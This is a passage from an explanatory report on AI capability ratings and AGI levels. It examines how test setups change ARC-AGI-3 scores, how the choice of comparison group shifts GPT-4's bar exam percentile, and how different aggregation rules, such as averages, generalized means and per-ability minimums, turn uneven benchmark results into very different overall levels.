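Each dimension runs from 0 to 5. The efficacy rating depends on the system's impact and on whether its environment is simulated, mediated (people carry its output into the world) or physical. A system with only minor impact gets E.1 in a simulated environment, E.2 in a mediated one and E.3 in a physical one. Greater impact raises each of those ratings by one or two levels. A system that can only observe gets E.0 in any environment.

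Goal complexity starts with a single goal that the system pursues directly (GC.1) or through a longer sequence of actions (GC.2). At GC.3 the system breaks a goal into subgoals, at GC.4 it balances many of them, and at GC.5 it can also generate goals of its own without limit. Generality starts with one task (G.1) and expands to a family of related tasks (G.2), several different domains (G.3), most human cognitive tasks (G.4) and all human cognitive tasks (G.5).

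A single overall level would hide differences between AI systems. AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy level because both can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, but AlphaGo can affect only a Go board, while Claude can operate a computer. Waymo's car scores highest on autonomy and efficacy, since it moves through real traffic, but it handles a narrower range of tasks than the chat-only ChatGPT-3.5.

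Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools one level higher than the other language model on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a stronger model, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly credit its better reasoning for the higher goal complexity. They do argue that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its tools and environment. A proper check would run the same model in two setups, and ARC-AGI-3 has provided one.

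### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

Capability scores can depend on the test setup, as autonomy levels do, even though the test fixes the task. The results on ARC-AGI-3, the series of games without instructions, show how much the setup can change a score.

At each turn of a game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that only actions that affect the game count towards the efficiency score, so a system isn't penalized for reasoning at length before a move. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent on the games, reports that the full set has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for evaluations by the organizers,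 and 55 private ones for competitions.

When ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier AI systems scored below 1%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similarly low scores for two models tested soon afterwards, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out why. The models often noticed what a key did but not how it could help them win. They mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they finished a level without understanding it. In one game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It then got stuck on the second level, which required the real rule.

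OpenAI suspected that the test setup was responsible for some of these apparent model failures. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems with the official software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

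OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the earlier thinking, and "compaction" summarizes old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. For comparison, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. (That figure is below 100% because the human baseline for each level comes only from people who finished it.)

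OpenAI ran this experiment itself and had an interest in the outcome, but ARC Prize soon found an even larger effect in its own tests. In September, the foundation ran OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games in two setups. The standard setup lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

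| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the highest in their columns, so they differ in reasoning effort as well as setup. At equal effort, the adapter adds between 36 and 81 points. Effort makes a large difference in the standard setup and almost none with the adapter. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

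OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's own software. The objection is fair, but the headline goes too far, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of help in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3%, though on the public games. Astra's near-perfect score required a better model as well as a better memory. It would also be wrong to credit the model with the whole increase from GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% to Astra's 99.9%. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

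In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. This result also came from a provider adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The setup may even change which model ranks first. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%, in a single column that doesn't separate the setups. Fable's higher score presumably also comes from an adapter. A reader who took one model's score from each source could rank either model first, depending on which score came from which source.

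Faisal reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score. But the winning score belongs to a contest entry that can run offline, and the competition has its own private games, so the two scores don't show which system is better at unfamiliar games.

### Which score is the model's?

ARC Prize argues that the standard setup makes comparisons between companies fair because it gives every model the same minimal interface. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself which notes to keep. Astra chose its own notes and invented a compact shorthand for the state of each game, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded two steps of a plan.

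OpenAI replies that its models learn during training to build on their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex preserve that reasoning. It argues that a test that discards the reasoning is a poor guide to real use. The two sides also disagreed about whether the standard setup was neutral. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize responded to the July experiment by saying that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings for fairness. They still disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked some features. If a rival's interface preserved reasoning by default, using the same setup would have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

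Both scores depend on the test setup as well as the model. A program has to show Astra the grid and determine what it sees again on the next turn, and discarding its reasoning is as much a choice as keeping it. Which score is better to use depends on the comparison. The standard setup is more useful for comparing companies or tracking progress over time, provided that it treats the models alike and stays the same. The adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, who can remember why they made their last move, and is closer to what a customer gets.

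More help would eventually make the comparison with humans unfair in the model's favor. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third setup, called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. ARC Prize now reports both standard and adapter scores and labels each, which seems the best solution.

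In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, three of whom also co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, argue that evaluators should rate the whole system, including any built-in tools. They note that companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and that the components may be impossible to separate. They also argue that people use a system with its instructions and tools in place, so a test of the bare model would not represent how it performs. They add that the human brain, too, has modules with different functions.

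Burnell and colleagues admit that if the rating covers the whole system, a model appears to become more intelligent whenever someone builds better software around it. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory. They say that, at the very least, the people in the comparison group should have the same tools as the system.

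The calculator comparison fits PRO-LONG better than it fits the adapter, because a calculator does part of the work, whereas the adapter mainly gives the model access to work it has already done. Rating the whole system is right for a buyer or regulator, who has to deal with the complete product. But it has a real drawback for anyone who wants to know why a score rose. A researcher tracking progress in models, for example, also needs to know how much the surrounding software contributed. ARC Prize's results show that outsiders can estimate this without taking the system apart, by keeping the model fixed and changing the setup.

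Anyone rating a whole system also has to define what it includes. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which examines the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, points out that OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, came from a more capable internal model. Astra helped formalize and verify the proof afterwards. Someone who counts this work among Astra's abilities is rating OpenAI's combined resources rather than the model customers can use.

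### What to write down before comparing placements

For each placement, record:

- the exact model version and its reasoning effort
- the product and mode, or the test software
- the tools it could use, including code execution and web search
- what it kept between steps, and what happened when the record grew too long
- what the user could do, such as edit the plan, approve a step, take over or only stop the agent
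- the surroundings it could affect, such as a simulated game, a website or a physical machine
- who chose the settings, and whether customers get the same ones

The record for Astra's 99.9% would show that GPT-6 Astra played simulated games at high effort in ARC Prize's provider adapter, without code execution, and with its reasoning preserved and long conversations compacted. The record for 62.7% differs in both effort and memory. Comparing 62.7% with 98.6% isolates the effect of the setup, because both runs used maximum effort.

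The record also needs updating when the system changes. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state an agent's maximum autonomy level, and a new tool or operating environment could invalidate a certificate even if the model stayed the same. If a source doesn't give the model version, the tools or what the system could remember, a difference between the score it reports and another score may come entirely from the setup.

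## Finding the tasks, comparison group and pass mark

A level's name is shorthand for a standard, but announcements often omit the details of that standard. For example, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Readers can check for these details by trying to fill in a sentence: "Under [conditions], the system did at least as well as [percentage] of [comparison group] on [share] of [tasks]." If the source doesn't fill a blank, the rater must have filled it by judgement. The sentence only fits schemes whose levels rank performance, so it helps to check that first.

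### What the levels put in order

The quickest way to find what a scheme ranks is to see what changes between neighbouring levels. In DeepMind's autonomy table, the person's role shrinks from one level to the next, so the levels rank human involvement. In OpenAI's list, the AI's activity changes, so the stages rank kinds of product by the work they do.

This is why "agent" can be the third of five stages on OpenAI's list and the top level on Morris and colleagues' list. OpenAI's descriptions cover what an agent does and for how long, but not how closely the user supervises it. Morris and colleagues use the word for a fully autonomous system, such as a kind of personal assistant they thought did not yet exist. They expect this level to require an Exceptional AGI or a superintelligence. They also assume such a system will act as people intend without constant oversight and will consult people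 when appropriate.

An assistant that spends three days organizing a conference and asks its user to approve every contract fits OpenAI's description of an agent. In DeepMind's table it would be at level 4 at most, because a person still guides the work. A headline announcing that AI had "reached the agent level" would therefore be correct only under OpenAI's scheme.

The two lists can put the same abilities in opposite orders. OpenAI places innovators, which can aid in invention, one stage above agents. DeepMind's list, by Morris and colleagues, uses scientific discovery with AI, such as work on protein folding, as its example of level 4, one level below an agent. A system that helps scientists make discoveries under their guidance would therefore rank above an agent on OpenAI's list and below one on DeepMind's. No table could convert one list into the other, because the kind of work a system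 does doesn't determine how much supervision it gets.

### Who the people are

For schemes that do rank performance, the comparison group matters as much as the percentile.

| Scheme and level | Comparison group |
|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, Emerging | An unskilled human |
| Levels of AGI, Competent to Exceptional | Adults who have the skill being tested |
| Levels of AGI, Superhuman | All humans |
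| AGI Score, 100% | A well-educated adult |
| DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework | A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education |
| OpenAI's stage two, company chart | Humans, not further described |
| OpenAI's stage two, press reports | A person with a doctorate |

These details can easily change in retelling, as they did with OpenAI's second stage. The company chart that Axios quoted mentions only "human-level" problem-solving. The fuller description, which Quartz also carried, compares the system with a person who has a doctorate but no tools, and only on basic problems. PYMNTS, working from the same Bloomberg report, mentions the doctorate but neither limit, so its readers would expect a much stronger system than the second stage requires. Even the fuller description doesn't give the subject of the doctorate, and a historian and a chemist would set very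 different standards for a chemistry problem.

The AGI Score's comparison group is well-educated adults, but the score is not a percentile. GPT-4's 27% means that it earned 27 of the 100 available points. Hendrycks and colleagues use the comparison group mainly to decide what to test. They include abilities that well-educated adults frequently have and exclude the combined expertise of all educated people. The standard may still be higher than it sounds. Their sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto (a way of posing a figure) in ancient sculpture, and many well-educated adults would miss at least one of these.

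Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier efforts, including the AGI Score and Chollet's work, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Under their 2026 framework, testers would measure people directly. They first give the AI system tasks covering ten mental faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. The testers calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

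Burnell and colleagues want a wide sample to capture the full range of human ability. They limit it to adults with an upper secondary education (high school in the United States) because many practical abilities develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling. They do not specify the sample's size or which country it should represent, and both could affect the results. To test for very high ability, they prefer the 99th percentile to the best score in the sample, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. This problem is worse for DeepMind's older Superhuman level, which requires a system to outperform every human, because no sample can include everyone.

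A percentile from the 2026 sample can't directly replace one from the 2023 grid. If one adult in a hundred could practise law, and an AI system answered legal questions better than everyone except those lawyers, the system would be at the 99th percentile of a representative sample but below every skilled adult. It would therefore not reach even Competent on the 2023 grid. For everyday reading, the two groups would give similar results, since nearly everyone with a secondary education can read. The choice of group matters most for specialist skills, the ones employers and professional regulators tend to ask about.

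Morris and colleagues don't always use their own comparison group. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert in the narrow column because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Expert requires reaching the 90th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, whereas being better than most people only requires beating more than half of a less skilled group. DALL-E 2 may have deserved the rating, but this comparison doesn't show that it met the Expert requirement.

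### One exam score against four groups

GPT-4's bar exam result shows how much a rating can depend on the comparison group. When OpenAI launched the model, it announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. If those test takers count as skilled adults, GPT-4 reached DeepMind's Expert level on this task.

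The score was 298 out of 400, and the most common pass mark is 270. The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, so anyone who wants one has to estimate it. The original researchers used results from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But most people who take the exam in February already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

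Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, reanalysed the result in 2024. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, he argues that the most accurate comparison is with first-time test takers, or with people who pass if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the average for first-time takers from official data and estimated the spread from New York's pass rate. The table gives his percentiles and the DeepMind performance level each would match on this task alone.

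| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple-choice half | Essay half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers, Illinois | About 90th: Expert, just barely | 95th: Expert | 69th: Competent |
| July test takers, Illinois | 68th: Competent | 86th: Competent | 48th: Emerging |
| First-time test takers | 62nd: Competent | 79th: Competent | 42nd: Emerging |
| People who passed | 45th: Emerging | 69th: Competent | 15th: Emerging |

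GPT-4's answers and score are the same in every row. The drop between the last two rows comes from removing the people who failed. Out of 100 first-time takers, about 62 score below GPT-4, and 31 of those 62 also score below 270. Without the 31 who fail, 69 people remain, and the other 31 who scored below GPT-4 make up 45% of them. (Martínez's summary gives the 48th percentile, which his own table assigns to a score of 300.)

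DeepMind's percentiles count only adults who have the relevant skill, so the choice of row depends on who has the skill the bar exam tests. Passing the exam is a natural sign of having that skill, which favours the last row and a rating of Emerging. A rater could also argue that law graduates taking the exam for the first time already have the skill and lack only the licence, which would make GPT-4 Competent. Either choice is reasonable. The February group is much harder to defend because most of its members had recently failed, so the exam result gives little support for a rating of Expert.

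"Emerging" is an odd label for a score above the pass mark, though, since an unskilled person would have little chance of passing. DeepMind's grid has no level for performance well above an unskilled person's but below the median skilled adult's, so a rater has to label it Emerging.

The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, VnExpress reports. His figures are estimates, and the 45th percentile is close enough to the 50th that a modest error could change the level. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half of the test, he got almost the same accuracy as the original researchers, about 76%. But among people who passed, GPT-4 was at the 48th percentile with bare instructions and the 82nd with detailed instructions and worked examples. That difference is enough to move it from Emerging to Competent on this half without changing the comparison group.

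The essay scores are less certain. The original graders were lawyers, but they compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland and did not report using the official marking guide or having bar examiners' training. Martínez calculates that a score nine points lower would put the essays below the 5th percentile of people who passed. He does not dispute that GPT-4 passed the exam as a whole, since its score was 28 points above the usual pass mark. The pass is more certain than the percentile because it doesn't depend on who else took the exam.

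Even a precise percentile on this exam would cover only one task, while a general level on DeepMind's grid requires results across most cognitive tasks. Multiple-choice questions about general legal principles are also not much like a lawyer's daily work.

### How many tasks are "most"?

Morris and colleagues don't fix the list of tasks or the required share of them. They also don't decide whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, are compulsory, or whether the people in the comparison group may use tools. They suggest that whether to allow tools may depend on the task. In judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, it may be more useful to compare it with a person whose car has modern driver assistance than with someone driving unaided.

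"Levels of AGI" supports at least three different pass marks. First, it says a system must reach the required performance on "most" tasks, and that one passing "the majority" of a future benchmark can be assumed to have the corresponding level for practical purposes. Both could mean anything above 50%. Second, it says the required share will probably be "a very high percentage", and gives 90% as an example of a rule without setting one. Third, it says that ruling out a level only requires finding "tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot adequately perform", so on a strict reading a few failures could be enough.

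These statements are compatible if a system may fail rare, specialized tasks but not ordinary ones. Morris and colleagues seem to intend something like this, since they say that undiscovered failures eventually become too unusual to matter. But raters then have to decide which tasks are ordinary. A system that can't remember a conversation from last week might pass 95% of a test of mostly short questions. One rater could consider the missing memory a minor gap while another considered it disqualifying.

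The choice of tasks can change the result even when raters agree on the pass mark and on how to grade each answer. Suppose a system matches the median skilled adult on 90% of language tasks but only 30% of tasks that involve learning and remembering. One rater tests it on 80 language tasks and 20 learning tasks, and it passes 72 language tasks and 6 learning tasks, or 78% overall. Another uses 20 language tasks and 80 learning tasks, and it passes 18 and 24, or 42%. If the pass mark is a simple majority, the first rater would call the system Competent and the second would call it Emerging. If the pass mark were 90%, both would call it Emerging.

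Announcements often use the word "many", which is even vaguer than "most". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on "many" cognitive tasks. It finds that the claim holds only under definitions based on task performance. The claim fails under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests or learning efficiency, and it can't be settled under economic definitions without evidence that AI is replacing labour. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so others need to check the exact verdicts. But "many" is a weak condition, since a system could outperform people on hundreds of tasks and still fail most of those on a longer list.

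### Is it too early for a fixed pass mark?

Morris and colleagues have serious reasons for leaving the tasks and the pass mark open. Nobody can list every task that a general intelligence might do, so they want a "living benchmark" with an agreed process for adding new tasks, and they think people from many organizations and disciplines should help design it. A fixed list could also reward developers for preparing their systems for those particular tasks. They consider the share of tasks a system should have to pass an open research question, and any number they chose would be hard to justify before the benchmark's tasks exist.

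DeepMind's later work partly supports this defence. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues still judged existing benchmarks insufficient to measure AI's cognitive abilities reliably. Google DeepMind launched a public contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities where existing tests had the largest gaps: learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), attention, executive functions such as planning, and social cognition. A pass mark chosen in 2023, when the grid first appeared, would have applied to a benchmark with major parts missing.

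The same gaps weaken any general level a rater assigned in the meantime. Morris and colleagues called learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help key prerequisites for generality, so their estimates were least certain on some of the abilities their definition emphasizes most. The defence explains why they didn't publish a final test, but it doesn't justify treating the levels as measurements.

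A benchmark can have a pass mark before it is final. According to AGI Society, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Eight is an arbitrary number, and people can still argue about whether a system has completed a particular task. But the number of successes required is clear, and anyone who thinks it is too low can say so. DeepMind could similarly publish a dated list of tasks and a provisional pass mark for a living benchmark, then revise both. Keeping the test questions private would make it harder to prepare for them.

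The 2026 framework reports a separate result for each of the ten faculties, so testers don't have to decide what counts as "most". For each faculty, they still have to choose the tasks and combine the results into one score.

Until DeepMind sets a pass mark, readers can check whether a rating would be the same under a lenient one and a strict one. The 2023 rating of frontier language models as Emerging (level 1) passes this check. The DeepMind team estimated that the models fell short of Competent on most tasks, so even a simple majority rule would have kept them at Emerging. The missing pass mark matters much more for a system that matches skilled adults on 60% or 80% of tasks, because a rater could defend either Emerging or Competent without misjudging the system's performance.

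## Combining uneven results into one level

Real AI systems have jagged profiles, a mix of very strong and very weak abilities, so their overall level depends on the aggregation rule. Raters might average the scores, weight some more than others or take only the lowest. These rules would all give 6 for a system that scored 6 out of 10 in every ability, but they can give different results for a jagged profile. Two raters can therefore disagree about the level even if they agree on the tasks, the comparison group and every pass mark. The AGI Score shows how large this effect can be, because Hendrycks and colleagues published the result for each of their ten domains as well as the total.

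### How the battery produces ten scores

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
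| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Most of the narrower abilities within a domain have a pass mark. To earn the two points for common sense, a system working without web search must score more than 85% on a set of questions about everyday physics and more than 80% on a separate set about ordinary moral judgements, with no partial credit.

Induction, which means working out a rule from examples, has a graded scale. The testers use Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which each pattern has a missing piece, and compare the system with a human population. The system gets no points below the 50th percentile, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two points at the 90th or above. The test has a verbal and a visual version, so a system can get up to four points for induction.

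Within a domain, strength in one area can already make up for weakness in another. A system gets full marks for science if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, so one that is proficient in physics and chemistry loses no points for knowing no biology. Hendrycks and colleagues cap the points this way to test for appreciable knowledge of science rather than knowledge of every subject.

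A domain score can also hide uneven results. GPT-5 scored 7 for reasoning, with full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind (working out what other people believe), half marks for induction and zero for adaptation, which was tested with a card-sorting game whose unstated rule changes without warning. Its 6 for hearing came entirely from transcribing speech and the quality of its own voice, and it scored zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart.

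A zero means that a system did not reach the pass marks, not necessarily that it has no ability. A system at the 49th percentile on the matrices gets the same zero for induction as one that solves none of them. This has little effect on an average but a large effect under rules that penalize zeros.

### One set of scores, several verdicts

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten domains | 27% | 57% |
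| Average without vision, hearing and speed | 34% | 63% |
| Domains with a score of 8 or more | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Lowest domain | 0 | 0 |

Each of these rules has a reasonable purpose. Someone who wants to assess only a system's thinking might drop the three domains that cover sight, hearing and reaction speed. Someone who wants to give a system a range of jobs might count the domains in which it is strong. The cut-off of 8 for a strong domain is arbitrary, and a cut-off of 6 would give GPT-4 two strong domains and GPT-5 five. The lowest score shows whether a system completely lacks ability in at least one domain.

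GPT-5 ranks at least as high as GPT-4 under all of these rules because it scores at least as high in every domain, and a higher domain score never lowers the overall result. Whenever one system equals or beats another in every domain, no rule of this kind can rank it lower, whatever weights or averages the rule uses.

The measured distance to AGI, however, depends on how the domain scores are combined. GPT-5 has covered more than half the distance if the scores are simply averaged, and its average is about twice GPT-4's. If the lowest domain score is used instead, GPT-5 has covered none of the distance, and OpenAI made no progress between the two models. A headline that GPT-5 is "57% of the way to AGI" therefore depends on the decision to take an average, even if every domain score is correct.

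### A mean that penalizes weak domains

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets exceptional ability in some domains offset failure in others. The proposed replacement uses the generalized mean, a family of averages that differ in how much they penalize low scores. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean with exponent p is:

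Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower exponents give the weak domains more influence. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so Fourati uses its limit, the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is lower still, and as p decreases toward negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

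For example, a system that scores 0.9 in one of two domains and 0.1 in the other has an ordinary average of 0.5, a geometric mean of 0.3 and a harmonic mean of 0.18. A system that scores 0.5 in both gets 0.5 on all three.

Fourati averages Mₚ over all exponents from −1 to 1 instead of choosing a single one. The final score is therefore half the area under the curve of Mₚ over that range. The curve is high and flat for a balanced system, while for a jagged one it drops steeply as the exponent decreases.

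| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Area-based score | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati started from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the current figure.)

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean impossible to calculate, so Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one in a million. The choice of floor has a large effect on the combined result, although Fourati describes this one as too small to affect the scores, which is true only of scores above zero. In a geometric mean of ten domains, each zero multiplies the result by the tenth root of the floor, which is about 0.25 for one in a million and 0.63 for 1%. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% instead of 16%, and the area-based scores would rise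 to about 36% for GPT-5 and 12% for GPT-4.

No test result supports one floor over the other. A zero in this battery means only that the system missed the pass marks, so its true ability could easily be above one in a million. The 24% is therefore much less precise than it looks.

The measure also changes sharply when a score rises from zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 3 out of 10 for memory storage instead of 0 and is otherwise identical. The plain average would rise by three points, but the area-based score would jump from 24% to roughly 55%. Fourati presents this as a strength, because fixing a serious gap could make the whole system more useful. That may be true, but the size of the jump comes mostly from the formula, so one modest improvement would look like a sudden leap towards AGI to someone who tracked only this score.

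Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than the plain average of 58% to its ARC-AGI-2 results, which were about 10% to 18% depending on the version. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on a hard set of reasoning questions. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit and another choice of test would favour the plain average or neither. For example, GPT-5.1, a close successor to GPT-5, scored 94% on a mathematics competition and 18% on ARC-AGI-2.

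### The same formula on 17 benchmarks

In a second version of the paper, Fourati applied the formula to 17 benchmarks instead of the ten domains. The scores came from Google DeepMind's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro, which compared it with three other models. The benchmarks cover areas such as science, coding, reading charts and using tools. The published scores give these averages:

| Model | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
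|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 6.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads under both rules, and Fourati gives it an area-based score of 67%. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 swap places. Each scores higher than the other on at least one benchmark, so their order can depend on the rule.

Two benchmarks cause the change. On a test of understanding computer screens, Claude scored 36.2% and GPT-5.1 only 3.5%. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, Claude scored 1.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0%. Even this 0.6-point gap matters because the harmonic mean magnifies differences near zero. The harmonic mean is meant to expose serious weaknesses, but it can also give great weight to a test that almost every model fails. Leaving out the mathematics problems would raise GPT-5.1's harmonic mean from 11% to 28%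 and Claude's from 17% to 42%.

Fourati averages over a range of exponents partly to soften this effect. Fourati also warns that no percentage can represent progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability. The formula can only account for weaknesses that the benchmarks test. These 17 leave out lasting memory, for example, so a model that forgets everything between sessions loses no points for it.

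### Requiring a minimum in every ability

Some schemes set a minimum for each ability, and a system has to reach all of them. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes levels from AAI-0, fixed automation, to AAI-4, "Full AGI", with a further level for superintelligence. (AAI stands for Autonomous AI.) The scale scores ten properties from 0 to 1, including planning, memory, use of tools, coordination with others and work done per dollar. These are some of the minimums:

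| Property | AAI-2, self-improving AI | AAI-3, "Baby AGI" | AAI-4, "Full AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Coordination | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

To reach AAI-2, a system must also keep at least 80% of its performance for seven days while websites and software change around it, with no human repairs. To reach AAI-3, it must also find and install a new tool that improves its results, and the improvement must disappear when the testers take the tool away.

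The scale also has an overall index, a weighted geometric mean, but a high index doesn't make up for missing a minimum. For example, a system that scores 0.65 on memory and 0.95 on everything else has an index of about 0.91. Even if it meets all the other conditions, it stays at AAI-2 because AAI-3 requires 0.70 for memory.

Chojecki's follow-up, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), is stricter. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning or tool use, and scores a system in each family by its worst result on any set of tests in that family. To reach a level, the system must pass the threshold in every family. The paper treats the full list of results as primary and any single score as optional.

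Minimums are easy to explain and hard to game by scoring high in one area, but they still require a choice about which abilities matter. Chojecki makes physical action optional and gives it no weight for software-only agents, because otherwise every chatbot would have an index of zero. Dropping vision and hearing from the AGI Score is the same kind of choice.

The thresholds are also untested, since Chojecki rates no real system and leaves the test tasks to future work. One set of entry requirements shows why a trial run is needed. At least 85% of the items a system retrieves must be correct and at most 5% may be false, but Chojecki defines the second figure as 100% minus the first, so at least 95% must actually be correct.

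An optional penalty for jagged profiles has a stranger flaw. It multiplies the index by the square root of the lowest score divided by the median score. Suppose a system has nine equally weighted properties and its middle score rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while it remains the middle score and nothing else changes. The adjusted index falls by about 7%, so the system gets a lower rating for getting better. Under a rule like this, even a system that equals or beats another in every ability could rank below it. (GPT-4 and GPT-5 would tie on their ten domain scores, because both have a zero.)

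### Can strength in one domain make up for absence in another?

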